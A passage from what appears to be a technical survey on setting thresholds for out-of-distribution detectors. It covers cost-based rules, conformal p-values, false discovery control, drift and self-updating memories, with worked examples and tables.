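$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(x)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{FA}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio. The right side is the same for every input, and it rises as OOD inputs become rarer and falls as misses become more costly.

For the two bell curves with means 0 and 2, the likelihood ratio at $x$ is $e^{2x-2}$, so the best threshold is

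$$\lambda = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{(1-\pi)\,c_{\text{FA}}}{\pi\,c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If misses and false alarms are equally bad and the base rate of OOD inputs is 50%, the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is 1.0, where both error rates are 16%. At a base rate of 1%, the threshold moves to about 3.3, where the detector misses 90% of OOD inputs. If a miss is also 100 times as bad as a false alarm, this almost exactly offsets the rarity of OOD inputs, and the threshold returns to about 1.0.

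The table shows what happens with 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. Costs are in units of one false alarm.

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Share of flags correct | Total cost if a miss costs 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | – | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.0 | 1,571 | 16 | 5% | 1,587 | 3,200 |
| 1.645 | 495 | 36 | 11% | 531 | 4,100 |
| 3.3 | 5 | 90 | 67% | 95 | 9,000 |

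When a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the best threshold lowers the total cost by only 5% compared with having no detector, and the conventional 5% false alarm rate (threshold 1.645) costs five times as much as having none. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest total cost is 1.0, although 95% of its flags are wrong. A threshold can therefore be well chosen even if most of its flags are wrong.

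### Why most flags can be wrong

At the 5% false alarm rate, the detector catches 64 of the 100 OOD inputs but also flags 495 ID inputs, so only about 11% of its flags are correct. At a base rate of 50%, with the same threshold and the same false alarm and miss rates, 93% of its flags would be correct. When ID inputs outnumber OOD inputs 99 to 1, half the flags are correct only if the false alarm rate is 1/99 of the share of OOD inputs the detector catches.

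Computer security researchers faced this problem long before OOD researchers did. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system because intrusions are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) gives a recent example from detecting AI-generated images. If 1% of images are synthetic, 57% of one detector's alerts are correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble's false alarm rate is 9.4 times higher. The paper advises users to derive thresholds from their own base rate.

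### Hard inputs and unfamiliar inputs

The cost rule resembles an older one for ID inputs that are hard to classify. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) credits C. K. Chow with proposing the older rule in 1970. In the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), a wrong answer costs 1 and declining to answer costs a fixed amount $c$ below 0.5. The classifier should decline when its chance of being wrong exceeds $c$. If $c$ is 0.2, it answers only when its top class has a probability of at least 80%.

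A deployed system meets both hard inputs and unfamiliar ones. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best rule for the mixture. It rejects an input when

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p(x)} > \varepsilon_1,$$

where $r(x)$ is the expected cost of the classifier's mistakes if $x$ is ID, $\varepsilon_1$ is the cost of rejecting an ID input, $\varepsilon_2$ the cost of answering on an OOD input, and $\varepsilon_3$ the cost of correctly rejecting one. With no OOD inputs, this is Chow's rule. With a classifier that never errs on ID inputs, it is the rule derived above, with $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3$ as the cost of a miss. The subtraction matters because a clinician also spends time on the cases that the detector flags correctly.

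Suppose a referral to a clinician costs 1, a wrong diagnosis costs 10, and 1% of photographs show a condition unfamiliar to the classifier, which it always misdiagnoses. For one photograph, the classifier has an 8% chance of error if the condition is familiar, and the likelihood ratio favoring an unfamiliar condition is 3. The expected cost of a diagnosis is 0.8 if the condition is familiar, and the possibility that it is unfamiliar adds 0.27. Neither amount exceeds the referral cost of 1, but their sum does, so the clinic should refer the case.

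All these rules need quantities that a detector can only estimate. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives a similar combined rule and shows that softmax can be a poor substitute for the likelihood ratio. Suppose a classifier is trained on cats and dogs, horses are OOD, and every image is as likely to show a cat as a dog. The classifier gives each class 50% whether the chance that the image shows a horse is 1% or 99%, so no threshold on its confidence can separate the horses from the cats and dogs.

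A user who has only such a score can still apply the cost rule by comparing how often ID and OOD inputs get each value. This gives a single threshold only if OOD inputs become steadily more common relative to ID inputs as the score rises. With the narrow alternative described earlier, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, the inputs to flag lie in the middle of the ID scores, so one cutoff cannot isolate them.

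### Fixing one error rate

Franc and colleagues acknowledge that costs are hard to state because the harms may come in different units, such as a clinician's minutes and a patient's health. An alternative, following Neyman and Pearson, is to cap one error rate and minimize the other. Narasimhan and colleagues define OOD detection as minimizing misses subject to a limit on false alarms.

Capping the false alarm rate makes the threshold much easier to find. Once someone has fixed the score and chosen a false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold depends only on the ID scores. In the running example, it is 1.645 whether the OOD mean is 2 or 4. However, the miss rate is 36% if the mean is 2 and 1% if it is 4, and the calculation doesn't show which case applies. The cap also leaves the question of cost unanswered, since someone still has to decide that 5% is acceptable.

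Franc and colleagues require the system to accept at least a certain share of ID inputs and at most a certain share of OOD inputs. Among the rules that meet both limits, they choose the one with the fewest classification errors on accepted ID inputs. This version needs no base rate, but a user who knows the base rate can replace the limit on accepted OOD inputs with a minimum share of accepted inputs that are ID. Some pairs of limits are impossible to meet. For example, for the curves with means 0 and 2, no threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and only 10% of OOD inputs.

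In a test on artificial data, Franc and colleagues required the detector to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. Selecting inputs by the likelihood ratio alone gave a 15.7% error rate on accepted ID inputs, and adding the classifier's risk lowered it to 13.3%. Using the classifier's risk alone could not meet both limits.

### A quantile of ID scores

In practice, people often know neither the OOD distribution nor the base rate, and have only a rough idea of the costs. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, list several ways to proceed. One is to use a quantile of ID scores as the threshold. The usual steps are:

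1. Set aside ID inputs that played no part in training, as a calibration set.
2. Compute their OOD scores and sort them.
3. Use the score that 95% of them do not exceed as the threshold.

With 1,000 calibration images, the detector flags any input that scores above the 950th-lowest calibration score. The method assumes that ID inputs in use will resemble the calibration set. Even if they do, the false alarm rate will differ somewhat from 5%, by an amount that depends on the number of calibration images. The method doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

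Serrà and colleagues also suggest ranking new inputs by score and inspecting only the highest, which suits a team that can review a fixed number of cases. If the team reviews the top 100 of the 10,000 inputs in the running example, about 32 will be OOD. The team would still review 100 inputs on a day when none were OOD.

Serrà and colleagues also suggest a threshold that needs no calibration data, which is to flag any image with a score above zero. Their score is the number of bits a generative model needs for the image minus the length of the compressed image file in bits, which makes it an estimated log likelihood ratio. A threshold of zero assumes a 50% base rate and, under the cost rule, equal costs. A base rate of 1% would raise the threshold by $\log_2 99$, or about 6.6 bits, which is only 0.002 bits per dimension for a small color image. The base rate would therefore matter little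 if the ratio were accurate, but a file compressor is a crude model of the OOD images a system will receive. Serrà and colleagues evaluated the score by AUROC, so they did not test any of their suggested thresholds.

### Tuning on a sample of outliers

Someone with OOD examples can try many thresholds on a mixture of ID and OOD inputs and keep the best. The criterion for "best" already involves costs and a base rate. A common criterion is "detection error", the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Minimizing it gives the same threshold as the cost rule with equal costs and a 50% base rate. So does maximizing Youden's index, which adds the shares of ID and OOD inputs handled correctly and subtracts one. The F1 score, by contrast, depends on how many outliers happen to be in the sample.

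The method also assumes that future OOD inputs will resemble the sample. Suppose a team tunes on outliers with a mean score of 4. The threshold with the lowest detection error is 2, where both error rates are about 2%. If the system then receives outliers with a mean score of 2, it will miss half of them.

Liang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the choice of outliers for tuning ODIN "appears to be unimportant". Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, found that the choice did matter for several newer detectors. They tuned each detector on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD and measured the share of outliers it missed when it accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs. The results varied enough with the tuning set that the ranking of the detectors could change. These experiments tuned the detectors' internal settings, not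 their final thresholds, but both kinds of tuning rely on the same assumption about future outliers.

### Misclassified images as stand-ins for outliers

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) proposed a way to choose a threshold without sample outliers. They run the classifier on held-out ID images, find the score threshold that best separates correct from incorrect classifications, and use it to detect OOD inputs. This assumes that the scores of misclassified ID images resemble those of OOD images.

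They tested it with CIFAR-10 as ID and a mixture of scenes and Tiny-ImageNet photographs as OOD, using both softmax and their own confidence score. Their score comes from an extra network output. During training, this output controls how much of the correct label the network receives as a hint, and the network is penalized for receiving hints. The table gives the detection error for each way of setting the threshold.

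| Network | Softmax, real outliers | Softmax, misclassified images | Learned confidence, real outliers | Learned confidence, misclassified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6% | 11.8% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
| WideResNet | 12.4% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 10.6% |
| VGG13 | 11.7% | 12.3% | 9.1% | 10.8% |

The substitute raised the error by at most 1.8 percentage points, but this was enough to change which score did better on DenseNet. Learned confidence beat softmax when the threshold was chosen with real outliers, but lost to it when the threshold was chosen with misclassified images. In every test, the substitute gave a stricter threshold than real outliers, so the detector flagged more in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. DeVries and Taylor regard this as an advantage because it makes the detector more cautious. Under the cost rule, it is an advantage only if misses are common or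 serious enough to justify the extra false alarms.

Classifiers often give OOD images high confidence, which weakens the assumption. In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 28% to 50% of images from unfamiliar categories, depending on the dataset, received a top probability of at least 90%. A threshold that separates low-confidence wrong answers from high-confidence right ones would probably accept many of these images.

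Accurate classifiers also make few mistakes from which to set a threshold. A network with the 4% error rate of DeVries and Taylor's DenseNet would make about 200 errors on 5,000 held-out images. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) still uses this method to set thresholds for a system that predicts the quality of arc welds. Under the error definition, where the goal is to catch wrong answers, misclassified images are actual examples of what the monitor should flag, not substitutes for them.

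### Holding out training classes

A team can also create outliers from its own training data:

1. Remove one class and train the classifier on the rest.
2. Find the threshold that best separates the removed class from the others.
3. Repeat for each class and average the thresholds.

The average then becomes the threshold for the classifier trained on all the classes. This assumes that truly new classes will be about as hard to detect as the removed ones.

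Ejilemele and Mendez-Mendez (2023), in *Continual Improvement of Threshold-Based Novelty Detection*, tested the method on a system that learns new classes one at a time. After each new class, they updated the threshold by averaging in the value that would have worked best for that class. They compared this with the system's original rule, which flags an image if its similarity to every known class is more than one standard deviation below that class's average, and with a "cheating" threshold chosen by looking ahead at the new class. The table gives the combined accuracy on known and new classes of handwritten digits.

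| Known classes | Original rule | Held-out classes | Looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.4% | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 68.0% | 76.8% | 83.1% |
| 7 | 50.9% | 57.7% | 61.8% |

Holding out classes recovered part of the possible gain, but none of its improvements in these rows was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. These thresholds maximized the geometric mean of accuracy on known and new classes. When the search maximized the ordinary average instead, with five known classes, the threshold chosen by holding out classes did worse than the original rule (88.1% against 91.7%).

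Mondal and colleagues tuned the internal settings of detectors on held-out classes, and compared this with tuning on two other substitutes for outliers: random noise and ID images with small adversarial changes. The table shows AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD. VRA and PLF both reshape the network's features before computing a score.

| Detector | Settings to tune | Noise | Adversarial images | Held-out classes |
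|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 1 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| ReAct | 1 | 88.9% | 88.1% | 91.0% |
| ASH | 1 | 73.3% | 81.0% | 76.3% |
| VRA | 3 | 74.7% | 88.9% | 91.5% |
| PLF | 7 | 87.8% | 87.2% | 91.6% |

Held-out classes helped most with the detectors that had several settings. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as ID, they gave the best result in 10 of the 12 tests for both VRA and PLF. No substitute was consistently best on ImageNet. These results don't directly evaluate thresholds, because AUROC does not depend on one.

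On ImageNet, all five detectors still did better on far-OOD data when tuned with OpenOOD's own set of real outliers than with held-out classes, by 0.3 to 3.4 points. But those outliers come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the far-OOD test sets, so the comparison favors them. Holding out classes also takes a lot of compute. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 networks for CIFAR-10 alone, with different classes removed.

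### Separate thresholds for each class

One threshold can accept 95% of ID inputs overall while its acceptance rate varies widely between classes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured this variation with a score based on the largest logit. With a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the threshold accepted between 91.2% and 97.5% of the images, depending on the predicted class. With a DenseNet on ImageNet, the range was 72.9% to 100%. If the mix of classes changes after deployment, the overall false alarm rate changes, even if the images within each class look the same.

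Guarrera and colleagues instead take the 95% quantile separately for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10, this narrowed the range of rates across classes to 94.9% to 95.0%. On new data with 1,000 images per class, chance alone would make the rates vary by about 0.7 points, so they probably set and checked the thresholds on the same images. If so, the improvement on new images would be smaller.

Separate thresholds can also increase misses. The average miss rate rose from 39% to 42% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 57% to 65% for the ImageNet network, although it fell from 73% to 71% for a CIFAR-100 network. The method needs enough held-out examples in each class to estimate that class's quantile, and Guarrera and colleagues name rare classes as its main limitation. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so two or three images determine each threshold. In the dermatology study, a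 condition could count as ID with 100 cases. Even if all 100 were used for calibration, only five would lie above the 95% quantile.

Setting a separate threshold for each class is most useful when one class dominates. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) examines tissue slides that contain healthy tissue and several known kinds of damage. A single threshold that accepts 99% of all scores rejects almost no healthy tissue but rejects a significant fraction of the known damage, because its scores are different. The paper therefore uses one threshold per class.

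Equal false alarm rates across predicted classes do not necessarily minimize cost. A clinic might want a lower threshold when the classifier's answer is "harmless mole" than when it is "possible melanoma", because a clinician will examine the suspected melanoma anyway. The cost rule can set different thresholds for the two answers if the cost of a miss depends on the predicted class.

### Threshold rules compared on plankton

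Chen and colleagues compared several threshold rules on the same classifiers. Ecologists use plankton images to estimate how common each kind of organism is, so the researchers judged each threshold by the error in those estimates. This error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, counting each known group and one "unknown" group. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 1 if the two sets of shares do not overlap. The researchers tested the softmax score on simulated communities of 500 images each, drawn from three datasets.

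| How the threshold was chosen | Baltic zooplankton | Baltic phytoplankton | Swiss lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of known organisms | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Highest F1 for detecting unknowns | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
| Catch 95% of unknowns | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Lowest community error on validation data | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

Setting the threshold to catch 95% of unknowns did the most damage, because it moved many known organisms into the unknown group. On the Baltic zooplankton dataset, an error of 0.695 means that the detector rejected at least 70% of the known organisms. Yet the paper reports a false alarm rate of only 31% for catching 95% of unknowns there. This is probably because the researchers set the threshold on validation unknowns, which came from different categories than the test unknowns and needed a much stricter threshold.

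The F1 threshold accepted only 43% of known zooplankton, perhaps partly because of the base rate. Unknowns made up 56% of the dataset's evaluation images, but at most 40% of each community in which Chen and colleagues fixed the proportion. A threshold tuned where unknowns are common will flag too many inputs where they are rarer.

Choosing the threshold by community error did best, though its advantage over accepting 95% of known organisms was small and almost disappeared on the lake data. The best threshold also depends on what the ecologist wants to know. Chen and colleagues tuned thresholds for other summaries of the zooplankton communities. A threshold tuned to identify the three most common groups got 82% of them right, compared with 74% for the one that minimized community error, but it more than doubled the community error. The threshold tuned to estimate the number of groups present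 did worse at that task on test data than the one chosen for community error.

### Whether 95% has a justification

In 2017, Liang and colleagues reported errors at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, without explaining the choice, and later papers cite them for this metric. One of these, *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, describes the metric as commonly reported but sets its own threshold to catch 95% of anomalies, the rule that did worst on the plankton.

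*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) treats "this input is ID" as a hypothesis to test, so accepting 95% of ID inputs corresponds to a significance level of 5%. But the 5% level is a convention in statistics too, and the Neyman–Pearson approach works equally well with 1% or 20%.

A user who always accepts 95% of ID inputs implicitly assumes very different relative costs in different settings, usually without knowing it. These can be calculated from the cost rule. For the curves with means 0 and 2, the likelihood ratio at the 95% threshold of 1.645 is about 3.6. With a base rate of 1%, this threshold is the best one only if a miss costs about 27 times as much as a false alarm. If the OOD mean is 4, a miss would have to cost about 410 times as much at the same base rate. With a base rate of 50% and an OOD mean of 2, a false alarm would have to cost 3.6 times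 as much as a miss.

Using the same acceptance rate makes errors easier to compare across papers, and setting the threshold this way requires only ID data. Accepting 95% of ID inputs also worked fairly well on the plankton, where the best possible softmax threshold would have lowered the community error only from 0.135 to 0.116 for zooplankton and from 0.154 to 0.136 for phytoplankton. These are reasons to agree on a rate that accepts most ID inputs, but 90% or 98% might have worked as well. A 95% rate can also be unusable when there are many inputs. A service that receives a million ID inputs a day would raise 50,000 false alarms daily.

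## Thresholds with guaranteed false alarm rates, and what drift does to them

A threshold at the 95% quantile of ID scores gives a false alarm rate close to 5%, but the exact rate varies by chance with the calibration set. Conformal methods give a guaranteed rate, as long as new ID inputs resemble the calibration set. They work with any score and need only ID data.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives practical reasons for wanting a guaranteed false alarm rate. Frequent false alarms tire reviewers and erode trust in the system, and with an ordinary threshold, operators often learn the false alarm rate only after deployment.

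### The conformal p-value

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, compare a new input $x$ with the $n$ inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ in a calibration set. The conformal p-value of $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S(x_i) \ge S(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$. To keep the false alarm rate at or below $\alpha$, the detector flags $x$ if $p(x) \le \alpha$.

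The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ inputs is equally likely. If $x$ is ID and comes from the same source as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores. The input with the $k$-th highest score has a p-value of $k/(n+1)$, so all $n+1$ possible p-values are equally likely, and the chance that the p-value of $x$ is at or below $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. Tied scores can only raise the p-value, so they cannot make a false alarm more likely.

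Suppose 12 of 999 calibration images score at least as high as a new image. The new image has a p-value of 13/1,000, or 0.013, so a detector with a 5% target false alarm rate flags it. This detector flags any image that ranks in the top 50 of the 1,000, and an ID image ranks that high with a probability of exactly 5%.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new image itself. Without it, an image that scored above the whole calibration set would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would flag it however strict the target. With 999 calibration images, an ID image scores that high once in 1,000 times. Counting the new image makes the smallest possible p-value 0.001, so a detector with a target of 1 false alarm in 10,000 would never flag anything.

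An image with a p-value of 0.013 has about a 90% chance of being ID, not 1.3%, if ID and OOD scores follow the two bell curves with means 0 and 2 and 1% of inputs are OOD.

The guarantee also doesn't limit the miss rate. It holds even if the score is a random number. The detector then flags 5% of ID inputs and 5% of OOD inputs, so it misses 95% of OOD inputs. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) make the same point in *The Signal in the Noise* about their detector, which relies on a generative model. A less accurate model should cause more misses but leaves the false alarm rate unchanged.

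### The guarantee for one particular calibration set

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. A team has only one set, and if that set's scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low for as long as the team uses it. Bates and colleagues note that teams with unlucky calibration sets may get systematically invalid results.

For a target $\alpha$ chosen in advance, the actual false alarm rate across calibration sets of size $n$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $\ell$ and $n+1-\ell$, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a 5% target, the average rate is 5.0%, and 95% of calibration sets give a rate below about 6.2%.

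Someone who looks at the scores first and then picks a threshold needs a bound that covers every threshold at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits how far the observed distribution of scores can stray from the true one. With probability $1-\delta$, the gap is nowhere larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 inputs and 95% confidence, this margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so for a 5% target the inequality guarantees only a false alarm rate of at most 9.3%. The table compares the two calculations.

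| Calibration inputs | Limit for one threshold fixed in advance | Limit that covers all thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9% | 18.6% |
| 1,000 | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| 10,000 | 5.4% | 6.4% |

A team that wants 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is at most 5% can use a stricter cutoff. With 1,000 calibration inputs, the team would flag new inputs that rank in the top 39, instead of the top 50, and its false alarm rate would average about 3.9%.

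The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz margin is the same size at every threshold, so it is wider than necessary at the highest ID scores, the only ones detectors use. Bates and colleagues derive adjustments that are tighter there. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, one of them raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, while the constant margin would raise it to 0.064. The smallest possible p-value, 0.001, rises to about 0.005 with their adjustment and about 0.04 with the constant margin.

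### Many inputs at once

In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, of which 100 were OOD, a 5% false alarm rate meant 495 false alarms and only 64 correct flags. A team that investigates every flag may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false alarms. The standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure:

1. Compute a p-value for each of the $m$ inputs and sort them from smallest to largest.
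2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $k\alpha/m$.
3. Flag the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values.

If the cutoff is $t$, at most about $mt$ ID inputs have p-values below it. The share of false alarms among $k$ flags is then at most about $mt/k$, which step 2 keeps at or below $\alpha$.

Conformal p-values complicate the argument because they all depend on the same calibration set. If its scores happen to be low, every new input gets a smaller p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, though again only on average over calibration sets. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead bounds the actual share of false alarms among the flagged inputs.

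Other ways of combining p-values do fail. Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any outliers, should raise a false alarm on 5% of purely ID batches. Bates and colleagues calculate that it does so on 20.5% when the batch is three times the size of the calibration set.

Controlling false discoveries can make the procedure miss most OOD inputs. With a 10% target and unlimited calibration data, it would catch about 81 of the 100 OOD inputs if their mean score were 4, but only about two if their mean were 2. A small calibration set can make this worse. With 999 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.001, so the condition in step 2 cannot hold for any $k$ below 100. The procedure therefore flags either at least 100 of the 10,000 inputs or none.

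### When ID inputs change

All these guarantees assume that new ID inputs are exchangeable with the calibration set. When the inputs change, the p-values of ID inputs are no longer evenly spread, and *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) uses this to work out when the change happened. If the standard deviation of the ID scores in the running example grows from 1 to 1.3 while the threshold stays at 1.645, the false alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

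We can correct for drift if we know exactly how the distribution of ID inputs changed. Let $w(x)$ be the density of ID inputs after the drift divided by their density before it. *ConfHit* (2026) describes a weighted p-value, due to Jin and Candès, in which each calibration input $x_i$ counts $w(x_i)$ times instead of once. If night pictures rise from 10% to 40% of a trail camera's ID images, each night picture in the calibration set counts four times and each daytime picture counts two-thirds of a time. This correction assumes that the extra night pictures are ID.

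In the single-author preprint *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured false alarm rates without a correction. The study covered 96 combinations of network, ID data and OOD data, drawn from images, text and scanned documents. With a target of 10%, the false alarm rate averaged 19.4% when thresholds were set on the training data and 10.0% when they were set on held-out test data.

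The "drift" here is the difference between training and test data, not a change over time. Balachandran traces it to features that vary more on test data than on training data. Shifting the average did not help, and correcting both the average and the spread with the true test values closed only about 75% of the gap. Balachandran argues that training data are all a real deployment has, but a team can often hold some back for calibration, as the usual procedure recommends. The 19.4% therefore shows how much harm violating the exchangeability assumption can do, but not how quickly a properly calibrated detector goes out of date.

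### Detectors that update themselves

Some detectors try to adapt to drift by learning from the unlabeled inputs they receive. *OODD* (2025), for example, stores the inputs that look most like outliers and scores each new input partly by its similarity to them.

Such a memory can fill up with ID data. Balachandran tested detectors of this type that add a fixed share of every batch to the memory. When outliers are rare and arrive in bursts, most batches contain none, so the detector stores the most unusual ID inputs instead. Similar ID inputs then get higher scores, and some of them enter the memory too.

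Let $\rho$ be the share of the memory that is really ID. Balachandran found that the share of new additions that are ID closely follows the line $a + b\rho$. The memory gradually takes on the composition of what the detector adds, so it settles where $\rho = a + b\rho$, or $\rho = a/(1-b)$. The last column below applies this formula to the reported values of $a$ and $b$.

| OOD share of inputs | $a$ | $b$ | ID share of the outlier memory |
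|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

When OOD inputs are very rare, $b$ is close to zero, so feedback from earlier mistakes has little effect. The memory fills with ID data because the detector has to add something from every batch. Feedback matters more as OOD inputs become more common.

When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of the stream, these detectors had an AUROC that averaged 0.163 lower than that of versions that never updated, and 0.114 lower in a repeat with new random seeds. Their false alarm rate fell toward zero because they flagged almost nothing, so an operator monitoring only false alarms would have seen no problem.

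Self-updating memories can also improve. In *Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (2026), memories that started with only wrong entries became 66% correct with one network and 73% correct with another. However, those memories held examples of known classes, not outliers.

Balachandran's remedy is to admit an input to the memory only if its conformal p-value, computed against a fixed set of ID inputs, is very small. The memory's contents then don't affect what is added to it, and ID inputs never made up more than 11.1% of it in the main experiments. But the detector still caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer outliers than one that worked without the memory and used the full allowed false alarm rate for the ordinary score.

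### Setting the threshold on unlabeled inputs

A detector can also keep its scoring function fixed and recalculate only the threshold from recent inputs. Suppose at most 5% of those inputs are OOD and the target false alarm rate is 10%. The detector can then flag the highest-scoring 9.5% of all recent inputs. At least 95% of the inputs are ID, so even if every flagged input were ID, the false alarm rate would be at most 9.5/95, or 10%.

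Balachandran's version estimates an upper limit on the OOD share from the inputs themselves and adds a margin for sampling error. In 1,695 tests where drift had clearly raised false alarms, its false alarm rate averaged 4.2% and reached 7.5% at most. In the median test, it caught 67% as many outliers as a threshold set with labeled ID test data.

The estimate of the OOD share can be too low if many outliers score like ordinary ID inputs, and a team cannot tell from unlabeled data whether this has happened. The team can avoid estimating the share by setting a limit on it by policy, such as "no more than 5% outliers". The guarantee then holds as long as the actual share stays within that limit.

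### The two-world argument

Balachandran proves that some loss of detection is unavoidable without labels. The proof compares two situations in which a detector would receive identical data. For a target false alarm rate of 10%, the old threshold $\tau$ is the value that 10% of the original ID scores exceed.

1. In the first world, there are no outliers, but the ID inputs have drifted. Their scores now follow a mixture: 95% come from the original distribution, and 5% come from the part of it above $\tau$.
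2. In the second world, the ID inputs have not changed. However, 5% of all inputs are outliers, and their scores happen to be distributed exactly like the ID scores above $\tau$.
3. The combined distribution of scores is the same in both worlds. Of every 1,000 inputs, 145 score above $\tau$.
4. A rule that sees only the old ID scores and the new unlabeled scores must therefore behave the same way in both.
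5. In the first world, all 1,000 inputs are ID, so the rule may flag no more than 100 of them. To catch as many outliers as possible in the second world, it should take these 100 from the 145 above $\tau$.
6. In the second world, outliers and ID inputs above $\tau$ have the same distribution of scores, so no rule can favor the outliers. Flagging 100 of the 145 catches 69% of them.

| Per 1,000 inputs | Drift, no outliers | Outliers, no drift |
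|---|---|---|
| ID inputs above $\tau$ | 145 of 1,000 | 95 of 950 |
| OOD inputs above $\tau$ | none exist | 50 of 50 |
| Flag all 145 | 14.5% false alarms | 10% false alarms, no misses |
| Flag the top 100 | 10% false alarms | 6.9% false alarms, 31% misses |

In general, if the target is $\alpha$ and the outliers make up a share $\pi$ of the inputs, the largest share of outliers that the rule can catch is

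$$\kappa = \frac{\alpha}{\pi + \alpha(1-\pi)}.$$

With a 10% target, this cap is 0.92 when 1% of inputs are outliers, 0.69 when 5% are, and 0.53 when 10% are. Someone with labels could tell which world applied and choose the right threshold, which would catch every outlier in the second world.

The theorem by Fang and colleagues concerned learning from ID data alone. Here the detector also sees the inputs it receives in use, but it still can't always tell outliers from unusual ID inputs. This result is a worst case because it requires the two to score exactly alike. If most outliers score far above every ID input, a label-free rule can exceed the cap. Balachandran therefore does not treat the closeness of the measured 67% to the theoretical 69% as proof that the method is nearly optimal.

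Balachandran brought outliers closer to the worst case by moving each one's features toward those of the nearest ID input. The detection rate of the detector with the protected memory fell from 61.5% to 4.1% when the outliers had moved halfway, while its false alarm rate stayed below the 10% target.

### Deciding whether drifted inputs are still ID

The two scenarios differ in whether the additional high-scoring inputs count as ID. A person could sometimes find out by looking at the inputs. For example, a dermatologist could tell whether the new photographs show an unfamiliar disease or familiar diseases under a different lamp.

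In other cases, we can't calculate whether a detector meets its false alarm target until we decide which inputs count as ID. Suppose a clinic starts marking lesions with a pen, and 5% of its photographs now show a mark that pushes their scores above $\tau$. Zhang and colleagues would count these photographs as ID, so the old threshold would give 14.5% false alarms and need to rise. Anthony and colleagues would count them as OOD, so the old threshold would still meet its target and correctly flag every marked photograph.

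### Paying for labels

Once OOD has been defined, a reviewer can quickly tell the two worlds apart by labeling inputs above $\tau$. None of the 145 such inputs are OOD in the first world, and about a third are in the second. If the reviewer checked ten of them at random in the second world, the chance of finding no OOD inputs would be only about 1.5%.

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, use labels to control the miss rate, which conformal methods leave open. They treat ID as the positive class, so the "false positives" in their title are misses. Their system works as follows:

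1. At first, an expert labels every input.
2. Once the system has a threshold, the expert labels everything it flags and a random 20% of what it accepts.
3. The system estimates the miss rate at each possible threshold from the OOD inputs found so far. An OOD input found among the accepted ones counts five times, to make up for those the expert did not check.
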